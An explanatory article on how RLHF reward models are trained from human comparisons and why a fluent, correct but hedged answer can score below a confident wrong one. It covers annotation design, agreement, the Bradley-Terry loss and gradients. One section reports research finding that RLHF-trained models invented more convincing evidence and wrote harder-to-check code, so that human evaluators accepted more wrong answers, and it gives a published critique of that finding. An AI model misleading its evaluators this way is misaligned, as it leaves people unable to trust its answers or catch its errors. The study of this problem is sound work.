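# How a reward model scores a single answer, and why a fluent, correct answer can score low

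## What a reward model does and where its score is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and one answer and returns a single number that predicts how much people would prefer that answer. Chatbot developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's judgments. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair they are shown. Developers train the reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

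A language model is a network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its input is called the prompt, and its output is called the response. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This makes it fluent and teaches it many facts, but doesn't reliably make it answer questions. For example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a short program and asked what one of the program's lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. Such questions often come with options on the web, so this was a plausible continuation of the text, but it was useless to the person who asked.

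### The three stages of RLHF

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI, is the usual reference for how RLHF is done. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages.

The team first had contractors write good responses to prompts. It then continued GPT-3's training on these demonstrations (about 13,000 training prompts) so that the model learned to imitate them. This step, called fine-tuning, is the same kind of training as before but uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

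The fine-tuned model then produced several responses to each prompt, and contractors, called annotators, ranked them from best to worst. Each pair of responses in a ranking gives one comparison, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. To make the reward model, the team took a version of the fine-tuned model and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a number, the score, instead of a next token. They trained it on comparisons from about 33,000 prompts to give the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one.

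In the last stage, the team trained the language model, called the policy, to get higher scores. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The roughly 31,000 prompts used in this stage had no human labels. Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and training a new reward model on them.

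Annotators preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

In the last stage, the reward model uses only the text of the prompt, the text of the response, and what it learned in training, without looking anything up. Correctness affects the score only to the extent that annotators noticed it when they chose between responses and the network can detect it in a response it was not trained on. The same is true of tone, length and wording, which are much easier to detect.

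### Why a learned score replaces people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called it "prohibitively expensive" to have annotators score every response themselves when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and the hours needed have grown since then.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran RLHF for around 800 steps, with a batch size of 128 and eight responses per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, as it usually does, the run produced about 820,000 responses. At one minute per response, a single annotator would need about 13,700 hours, or close to seven years of full-time work, to score this one training run. The reward model learned from 82,000 comparisons, not all of which were made by people.

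If people scored the answers, the delay would probably be a bigger problem than the cost. Wang and colleagues update the policy after every batch, and each batch has to come from the current policy. People would therefore have to make about a thousand new judgments before each update, while the computers sat idle. Annotators for the reward model, however, can do their work before the run begins.

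Developers use a written rule where they can, because it takes even fewer resources than a reward model. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues compare the final answer with the known one, and for programming they run the code. They kept mathematical prompts out of the RLHF stage because including them had lowered the model's score on a competition mathematics test by 2%. But nobody can write a rule for a good letter of condolence. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how such methods merge people's judgments, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can spell out what makes it acceptable. Developers can train a reward model on those judgments without anyone having to spell out the criteria.

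According to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, the most common kind of reward model learns from comparisons and returns one number for the whole response. An outcome reward model instead estimates, at each token, how likely the response is to end in a correct answer, and a process reward model grades each step of a chain of reasoning. These last two kinds need labels of right and wrong, so they suit mathematics but little of what people ask a chatbot.

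### What developers do with a score

The reward model is named for its use in training, where its score serves as the reward. This use has the deepest effect because it changes the policy itself.

In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n responses to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. As n increased, the quality of the summaries, as people judged it, stopped improving sooner and at a lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model's score.

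Developers can use a reward model's score to filter training data. They generate many responses, discard the low-scoring ones and train the next model on the rest, sometimes over several rounds. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) lists filtering, best-of-n and automated red-teaming among the techniques beyond RLHF that rely on reward models. Automated red-teaming searches for prompts that make a model misbehave.

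Researchers also use a reward model's score for smaller decisions. Ouyang and colleagues used it to choose which saved version of their fine-tuned model to keep. To give plain GPT-3 a fair chance in the evaluation, they also put introductory text before each prompt to help it behave like an assistant. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text, and they chose the one with the highest reward model score.

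### From Atari games to chatbots

The modern version of the idea began with games and simulated robots rather than language. Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the game score or any other built-in measure of success. Instead, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds per pair. A network learned a reward from these choices while the program trained to increase that reward. People saw less than 1% of the program's activity. With about an hour of human time, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior whose reward is hard to write by hand.

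Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, but only to one narrow task, summarising Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of annotator hours. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on demonstrations. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues extended the training to many tasks, using prompts from OpenAI's customers that ranged from brainstorming to fiction to questions about code.

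Scalar reward models, which return a single number, are still used, now alongside automatic checks. Wang and colleagues built theirs from an open language model with 72 billion parameters. Its score was the reward throughout their RLHF stage, apart from an extra penalty for responses that switched from English to another language. One of their smaller policies rose from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, a test in which another language model grades the responses. The same policy fell from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, which mechanically checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to training prompts that resembled those in the test, and partly to the reward model, because the qualities that people like can conflict with strict constraints. They reversed the fall in a later stage with rule-based checks. Fein and colleagues wrote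 in 2026 that RLHF "remains a popular method", and they tested five existing reward models for bias.

### What is the capital of Mauritania?

The answer is Nouakchott, which can be worded in several ways. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used this question in *Relying on the Unreliable* to illustrate how a few words around an answer change how people interpret it. The table gives three correct responses similar to theirs and a wrong one that names Nouadhibou, the country's second-largest city.

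| Response | Wording | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| It's Nouakchott. | plain statement | yes |
| I'm certain it's Nouakchott. | strengthener | yes |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott. | hedge | yes |
| I'm certain it's Nouadhibou. | strengthener | no |

A plain statement has no wording about how certain it is. A strengthener expresses certainty, and a hedge, which Zhou and colleagues call a weakener, expresses uncertainty. A hedged answer can still be specific. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" names a city that anyone can check. "It's a city on the coast" contains no hedge but is too vague to answer the question.

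Confident wrong answers also occur in practice. Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models from 2023 multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions that invited them to express their certainty or explain their reasoning. Of the responses that included a phrase expressing certainty, 47% were wrong.

All four responses are short, grammatical and fluent, and a reward model should ideally score the three correct ones above the wrong one. Fein and colleagues use roughly this standard, that a correct answer should score at least as high as a wrong one, even if the correct answer is hedged. Reward models often don't meet it. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models at scoring correct answers above wrong ones dropped by 22.6% on average. So a fluent, correct answer may score low, which is the first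 of two puzzles about these scores.

Tests of an older open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project suggest that confidence alone does not earn a high score. Zhou and colleagues gave the model questions about capital cities, with phrases such as "I think it's" as the responses. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, while phrases that stress certainty scored only 0.82 and hedges scored −1.86.

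A reward model can also favour hedged answers. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and went through the size, weight and density of the cannonball, although the pumpkin very likely explodes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", which may have led the annotators to favour hedged responses and the reward model to learn that preference. If they are right, how a reward model scores hedges depends a great deal on what the annotators were told.

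The effect of a low score depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose the reward model scores the hedged answer naming Nouakchott below the confident one naming Nouadhibou. In best-of-n selection, one user gets the wrong city. In data filtering, answers that express honest doubt are removed from the next model's training examples. When the score is used as a reward during training, the policy learns to stop expressing uncertainty on this question and presumably on many others.

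The second puzzle is that people may dislike an answer that scores high. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, some lightly and some very hard, and asked annotators to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, annotators liked the summaries less than the scores predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

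Such disagreements also appear without extreme training. In another test, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators make small edits that improved a summary, and looked at the edits that also made it shorter. A separate group preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the team's larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The team interpreted this as a bias towards longer summaries.

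Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model gives a response the same score for everyone, and so treats conflicting opinions as noise around one shared view. The contractors who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. Even a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would, on many prompts, give its highest score to a response that some of the contractors had rejected.

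## Collecting the human comparisons

How often annotators disagree depends partly on what a developer shows them and asks them to do. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published their comparisons together with the annotators' guidelines, the filtering rules and the annotators' written reasons, which makes their dataset a good worked example. (Their lead author is not the Wang of *Nemotron-Cascade*, although both teams are at NVIDIA.)

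### Choosing prompts and responses

Collection starts with prompts. HelpSteer2, the dataset the team added its comparisons to, has about 10,000 real-world prompts with two responses each. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a reward model has to generalise from a selection like this to other prompts, and from a small group of annotators to everyone who uses the chatbot. If all the prompts are easy, a capable model answers them correctly without hedging, and annotators never have to choose between an honest hedge and a confident mistake. To collect judgements on that choice, a developer needs questions that the model often gets wrong.

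The responses can come from several models, for variety, or from the current policy, so that they resemble the text the reward model will later score. Sampling one model repeatedly often produces the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues note that comparisons between such near-duplicates add little, because the choices mostly reflect minor personal tastes. Two responses that name Nouakchott, one with a hedge and one without, are near-duplicates. To find out what people think of the hedge itself, a developer has to write such pairs deliberately and collect enough choices on each to average out personal tastes.

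The order of the responses on the screen may also matter. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured the response they read last. Randomizing the order within each pair keeps stronger models from systematically appearing second, and it keeps any preference for the last response from favouring a particular model.

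### Pairs, rankings and ratings

An annotator who chooses between two responses provides one comparison, while one who ranks K responses provides K(K − 1)/2. Each response pairs with K − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Ranking four responses gives six comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Ranking also saves reading, since the annotator reads nine responses instead of 36 separate pairs. It rules out circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

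However, the 36 comparisons from ranking nine responses contain much less information than 36 independent judgments. If the annotator mistakenly puts the best response last, that one mistake makes eight comparisons wrong. Several long responses are also hard to keep in mind together. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five responses to each prompt but showed them two at a time, because they expected that five would overload annotators and make them less attentive.

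Annotators can instead rate each response separately. A rating shows whether a response is good or merely better than a bad alternative, and ratings of several qualities show where it falls short. HelpSteer2's annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on five-point scales, then chose between the two responses. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the choice. But a five-point scale is coarse, and annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating.

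Neither format is clearly better for training. On RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 comparisons, the team's best reward model trained from scratch on choices scored 92.7, and one trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Converting ratings into choices worked less well in their early experiments, so collecting labels in the format the training will use is safer.

Asking annotators for ratings first may also influence their choice. Hosking and colleagues found that when annotators checked a response for specific errors before giving an overall score, the score correlated more strongly with those errors. They call such scores biased, but a developer who wants correctness to count for more can use the effect.

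### Ties and strength of preference

After the ratings, HelpSteer2-Preference gave annotators seven options for comparing two responses. Either response could be "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and the seventh option was that neither response was valid. The team left out a tie option to keep annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look closely at small differences.

Even though annotators had to choose, averaging their choices for each pair still produced ties. The average rounded to zero for 22% of pairs, and the team left those pairs out of training. A developer who allows ties can keep them and count each one as half a win for each response, as Halpern and colleagues describe.

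When annotators have to pick one of two responses, the instructions for close cases matter a great deal. HelpSteer2-Preference instructed annotators to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise equal. This is a sensible defence against padding, but it can unintentionally penalise hedging, because a hedge nearly always makes a response longer. For example, "It's Nouakchott" is shorter than "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott".

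Recording how strongly annotators prefer a response lets researchers separate serious faults from trivial ones. Without this information, rejecting a response for a factual error looks the same in the data as rejecting one for a clumsy sentence. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" meant that the responses did not differ in correctness or in following instructions, whereas a correct response was "much better" than an incorrect one. Recording strength also gives annotators more to disagree about, since they must judge how much better a response is as well as which one is better.

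### How much annotators agree

Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, gave each pair to three to five of them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. This measure compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if annotators' choices were unrelated, and counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The raw choices had a kappa of 0.489, which the team calls moderate.

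For each pair, the team then kept the three most similar choices, coded from −3 to 3 with no zero. It discarded the pair if these three spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs. Kappa rose to 0.843, then to 0.878 after the team removed pairs with an average of zero. The final dataset has 7,118 comparisons.

These higher values are weak evidence of how much people agree in general. If three choices span at most two points and favour different responses, they must all be −1 or 1. Their average then rounds to zero, and the second filter removes the pair. So in every remaining comparison, the choices the team kept all favour the same response. A pair with the choices −1, −1, −1, 3 and 3 would be kept as unanimous, although two of the five annotators strongly preferred the other response. Filtering gives the reward model cleaner examples but removes the evidence that people disagreed.

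Disagreement among annotators limits a reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives a higher score to the response the annotator preferred. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers the more popular of two responses. A perfect reward model would score that response higher and match a randomly chosen annotator with probability p. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

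InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If the same share of annotators prefers the more popular answer in every comparison, that share must be about 84%, so no reward model could match individual annotators more than about 84% of the time. If annotators are instead unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 73% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is only 73%. Other patterns give limits between these two. An accuracy of 80% on such data could therefore be close to the best possible, and 95% would be a reason to suspect a mistake in the test.

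The limit is higher when each test label is a majority vote. With three annotators per comparison and p at 0.84 throughout, the best possible accuracy is about 93%. If the developer removes contested pairs, the limit rises further, but the result then applies only to pairs on which people agree. Kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference can't be converted into such a limit, because it mixes disagreements about which answer is better with those about how much better it is.

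A reward model can also perform poorly for reasons other than disagreement. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset with over 160,000 comparisons. They measured how well the models' scores separated chosen from rejected responses using ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the text, all ten models stayed below 0.74. The best reached 0.84 when they added each response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. These features can all be computed from the text, so the text-only models did not capture some of the information in it that helps predict people's choices.

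The quality of the choices matters too. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that reward models built on Llama-3-70B, an open language model, scored at most 60% on RewardBench's hard chat questions when trained on HH-RLHF or either of two other older datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The same language model scored above 80% after training on HelpSteer2.

### What a choice leaves out

A choice shows which response the annotator preferred, but not why. HelpSteer2-Preference therefore asked annotators to explain their choices in writing, and the explanations averaged about four sentences. When the team had a language model classify them, 61.4% discussed correctness or completeness, and only 5.9% mentioned style, such as politeness or persuasiveness. The team credits its guidelines for this focus on substance. But tone may also influence annotators without their noticing, and they can't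 report reasons they are unaware of.

Hosking and colleagues tested this by having five language models from 2023 write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models wrote some responses under a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, and others under one to be authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive each response was. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses for comparison. The table shows the percentage of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error.

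| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found about three times as many factual errors in the cautious responses as in the authoritative ones, while the researchers found about half as many in the cautious responses as in the authoritative ones. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, but crowdworkers still trusted them less.

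The exact percentages are uncertain. If the researchers spread their sample evenly over the five styles they tested, two of which varied the complexity of the language, they checked only about 60 responses in each. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. But the crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers in every row, and missed most of them except in the cautious responses. Time pressure helps explain this. The instructions asked the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay of £0.60 per pair, at a median of over £13 an hour, implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for several kinds of error.

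In an earlier part of the study, annotators agreed least about factual errors and most about refusals, which are easy to spot. Factual errors also lowered the overall quality scores much less than refusals did. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Confident wording may not have caused the higher scores, since good responses may also sound more assertive. Either way, assertiveness would help a reward model trained on such scores predict them.

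### When people approve wrong answers

A policy trained against a reward model may learn to exploit these weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people become worse at spotting a model's mistakes after the model has gone through RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. The team hired 35 experienced readers, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes to judge each answer, though reading the whole passage would probably take most people more than ten. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

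RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted their answers more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was trained on judgments of the same task. When the reward model was trained on general chatbot preferences, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, where the reward was based on passing the two simplest tests, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

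The readers' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the version trained with RLHF invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. The programs became harder to read after RLHF, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they were not putting in less effort.

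A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause. They went through the code and found that training had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

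Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy hardly improved, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They found milder problems in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short, but did not rerun that experiment.

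Researchers from the original study defended the design in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that cutting inputs short is common in practice.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its measurements stand. Paid readers given three minutes and a long passage accepted most of the wrong answers from the models trained with RLHF. It is much less certain that RLHF produces such answers when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. The one rerun suggests that RLHF may instead make the policy more accurate in that case. These results are a good reason for developers collecting comparisons to give annotators the source text and enough time to use it, and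 to give the reward model the same text.

### What the instructions could say about hedges

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines ranked correctness second, after following the prompt's instructions and ahead of formatting and clarity. Under another rule, annotators should prefer the response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. That rule doesn't apply to a question about the capital of Mauritania, which has a definite answer.

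An annotator who checked the facts would mark the hedged response naming Nouakchott as much better than the confident one naming Nouadhibou. If both responses named Nouakchott, the plain statement would probably win slightly because it is clearer and shorter. If both named Nouadhibou, the annotator would choose "neither response is valid", and the team excluded those judgments. A hedge on a wrong answer is useful because it warns the reader to check, but the reward model would never receive a comparison in which a hedged wrong answer beat a confident wrong one. For questions with a definite answer, it would mostly learn that plain statements beat hedges when everything else is equal.

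A rule that covers these cases could read:

> Check the main claim before you consider how confident the response sounds. If only one response is right, choose it, even if it hedges. If both are right and the answer is well established, you may choose the plainer one, but only as "slightly better". If both are wrong, choose the one that expresses more doubt. If nobody knows the answer, choose the response that makes this clear. If you cannot check the claim in the time you have, mark the pair "could not verify" and do not choose.

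The last instruction keeps annotators from judging by tone when they can't verify a pair. Those pairs will tend to be about difficult questions, where hedges matter most, so the developer should pass them to specialists with more time instead of discarding them.

Whatever rules annotators are given, they can't tell whether a hedge is honest, because they see only two responses to one question. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is a fair warning if the model gets many capitals wrong, but misleading if it always gets them right. To judge the hedge, an annotator would need the model's record on many similar questions.

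A developer can at least check whether annotators follow the rule. Hosking and colleagues tested annotators' attention by mixing in responses to a different prompt, and annotators rated these lower than the real ones more than 97% of the time. A developer could similarly mix in pairs that contain a hedged correct answer and a confident wrong one. If annotators often choose the wrong answer, the developer should fix the instructions or the time limit before training a reward model on their choices.

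## Training a model to turn comparisons into scores

A comparison records which of two responses an annotator chose, but a reward model has to score a single response. Developers therefore have a network score each response separately, then adjust the network so that the difference between the scores predicts the annotator's choice.

### From text to one number

A reward model usually starts out as a language model that already follows instructions. For each token, the network computes a hidden state, a list of numbers (several thousand in a large model) that represents the token in its context. A language model's last layer turns a hidden state into the chance that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To make a reward model, the developer replaces this layer with a linear layer that has one output. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Huo,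 Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write this as a single equation, which in slightly different notation is:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token, w is the list of weights and r is the score.

The developer uses the last token because these networks read from left to right. In "It's Nouakchott, I think", the hidden state at "Nouakchott" doesn't reflect the hedge that follows. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes code for this step that skips the filler tokens used to pad short responses to the length of longer ones.

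Because the same weights apply to every response to every prompt, correctness can raise the score only if the hidden states of correct and incorrect responses differ in a way that a weighted sum can detect. To test this, Huo and colleagues froze a range of models and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of each to predict annotators' ratings of six qualities. In the harder version of the test, the classifier chose between "incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct". For four models trained on preferences, with 8 or 13 billion parameters, it was right only 43.8% to 51.5% of the time. In all four, correctness was harder to predict than the other qualities, which included harmlessness, coherence and verbosity. Annotators' own mistakes in rating correctness may explain part of this.

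### From two scores to a probability

To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a positive strength p, and that people prefer A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). A response three times as strong as another wins 75% of the time. A network's output can be negative, so developers set p = e^r, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives:

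P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

This model makes a strong assumption about how people choose. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the odds multiply, so the model predicts that about 84% prefer A to C. Real annotators may not choose this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the model as a convenient approximation to a messier process, in which fatigue, expertise and conflicting values also affect the choices.

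### The loss and what it changes

Training needs a measure of how badly the scores predicted a choice, called the loss. For one comparison, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a reward model gives "It's Nouakchott" a score of 1.2 and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" a score of −0.4. The difference is 1.6, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose the plain statement with probability 0.83. If the annotator does choose it, the loss is 0.18. If the annotator chooses the hedged response, which the model gave a probability of 0.17, the loss is 1.78.

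The logarithm matters when annotators disagree. If a share p of them choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability of that choice, σ(r_A − r_B), equals p, which means a score difference of ln(p / (1 − p)). Lambert notes that maximising the average probability is not the same as maximising the average log-probability. If training maximised the average probability, a 60% majority would be enough to push the scores apart without limit, because predicting the majority's choice with certainty would give the highest average.

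To reduce the loss, the training algorithm computes the loss's gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If Δ = r_chosen − r_rejected, the gradient is −σ(−Δ) with respect to the chosen response's score and +σ(−Δ) with respect to the rejected one's. Training therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by equal amounts, each proportional to σ(−Δ), the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice.

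| Score difference (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Force on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | 0.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A comparison whose label contradicts the model's prediction therefore changes the model about five times as much as the same comparison with the label reversed. The change is the same size whether the model or the annotator was wrong about a fact.

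The scores are not parameters themselves, so this force acts on the network that produces them. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, derive the gradient for the weights of the linear layer:

gradient for w = −σ(−Δ) × (h_chosen − h_rejected)

Each update adds a small multiple of the difference between the two hidden states to the weights, w. Training also changes the earlier layers, moving the chosen response's hidden state in the direction of w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues found that the length of w stayed close to its random starting value of about 1 in all the models they trained. They conclude that the scores spread out mainly because the hidden states move apart, although w can change direction without changing length.

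### A recipe from *Nemotron-Cascade*

Wang and colleagues built the reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open chat model, and trained it for one pass (epoch) through their 82,000 comparisons. Each update averaged the gradients from a batch of 256 comparisons, so the run took about 320 updates. They used AdamW, the standard training algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.000002. With AdamW, a parameter usually changes by no more than about the learning rate per update, so a typical parameter ended up less than 0.001 from where it started. The reward model therefore probably inherited most of what it can detect in a text from the chat model.

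The choice of starting model therefore matters. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the RewardBench score rose from 92.0 with 7 billion parameters to 95.2 with 72 billion. The smaller reward models also tended to respond more to style than to overall quality. Hedging is partly a matter of style, so a small reward model may be more likely to penalise it regardless of content, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. The newer Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering, worked less well. With 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 scored 93.2, while Qwen3 scored 91.7 with its reasoning mode off and 46.4 with it on. The team suspects that Qwen3's training concentrated on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

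According to Lambert, training usually lasts one epoch to avoid overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training examples but not on new ones. Wang and colleagues also tried training for longer and found that one epoch worked best.

This is partly because the loss approaches zero as the score difference grows but never reaches it, so a second pass would keep widening differences that already have the right sign. It would also push hardest on the comparisons that the model still gets wrong. After a full pass, many of these are probably annotators' mistakes or matters of taste, and a network with billions of parameters can memorise them individually. Hong and colleagues tracked the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses in two 3-billion-parameter models. The distance kept growing during training and varied increasingly between comparisons. They argue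 that this uneven growth causes reward models to do poorly on unfamiliar prompts and responses.

A single pass also makes the training loss a fair estimate of how well the model predicts new choices of the same kind, because the model scores each comparison before learning from it. The estimate is less reliable when the comparisons come from rankings. Ranking nine responses puts each one in eight comparisons, so if the developer shuffles all the comparisons together, the network sees every response eight times in a single epoch.

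### Why fluency can earn nothing

Training uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so whatever contributes equally to both has no effect. Zhao proves this for a constant. Adding any amount c(x), which may depend on the prompt but not on the response, to both scores leaves every predicted probability unchanged:

(r_A + c(x)) − (r_B + c(x)) = r_A − r_B

The same subtraction removes any quality that the two responses share. Imagine a hidden state with just three numbers, which are 1 or 0 depending on whether the response is fluent, correct and hedged. (Real hidden states have no such labels.) Suppose an annotator chooses "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" over "It's Nouadhibou":

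| | Fluent | Correct | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected: It's Nouadhibou. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The update to the linear layer is proportional to the last row, so the weight for fluency does not change. The model learns to score fluency higher only from comparisons in which one response is less fluent than the other, and modern language models rarely produce such pairs. A reward model may well give garbled text a low score, but fluency gives a response no advantage over other fluent responses.

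Correctness cancels in the same way when both responses are right. If the two responses are "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", the reward model can learn only from the difference in wording. When both responses are wrong, training still raises the score of whichever one the annotator chose.

The last row of the table also shows a different problem. The update raises the weights for correctness and hedging by the same amount, because the comparison contains no information about which of them the annotator cared about. Training can distinguish the two only with other comparisons, in which correctness and hedging vary independently. In a real example from Huo and colleagues, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave a short, accurate answer about the function of mitochondria 1.23 and a long-winded, inaccurate one −0.92. The scores are in the right order, but it is unclear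 from them whether the second answer scored lower because of its error or just because of its length.

Developers can influence what cancels by choosing which responses to pair. Zhao points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or refusals but not about subtle errors. Wang and colleagues added harder pairs, in which a weaker language model answered the prompt and a stronger one answered a slightly off-topic version of it. The stronger model's response was the bad one, so the reward model couldn't find the better response just by recognising the more capable model's writing.

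They also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, which would have produced pairs that were equally fluent but differed in correctness. They report that this was unsuccessful but give no details, which is a pity because such pairs seem the most direct way to train a reward model to favor correctness over polish.

### An invented example with a hedge and an error

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a hedge can outweigh correctness in a response's score. Suppose the score is the sum of only two effects, one from whether the response is correct and one from whether it contains a hedge.

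When two responses are equally correct and only one is hedged, annotators choose the hedged one 40% of the time. The loss is lowest when a hedge changes the score by ln(40/60) = −0.41. When neither response is hedged and only one is correct, annotators choose the correct one 70% of the time, so correctness adds ln(70/30) = 0.85. A hedged correct response therefore scores 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44 higher than an unhedged wrong one, and the model predicts that annotators will prefer it 61% of the time.

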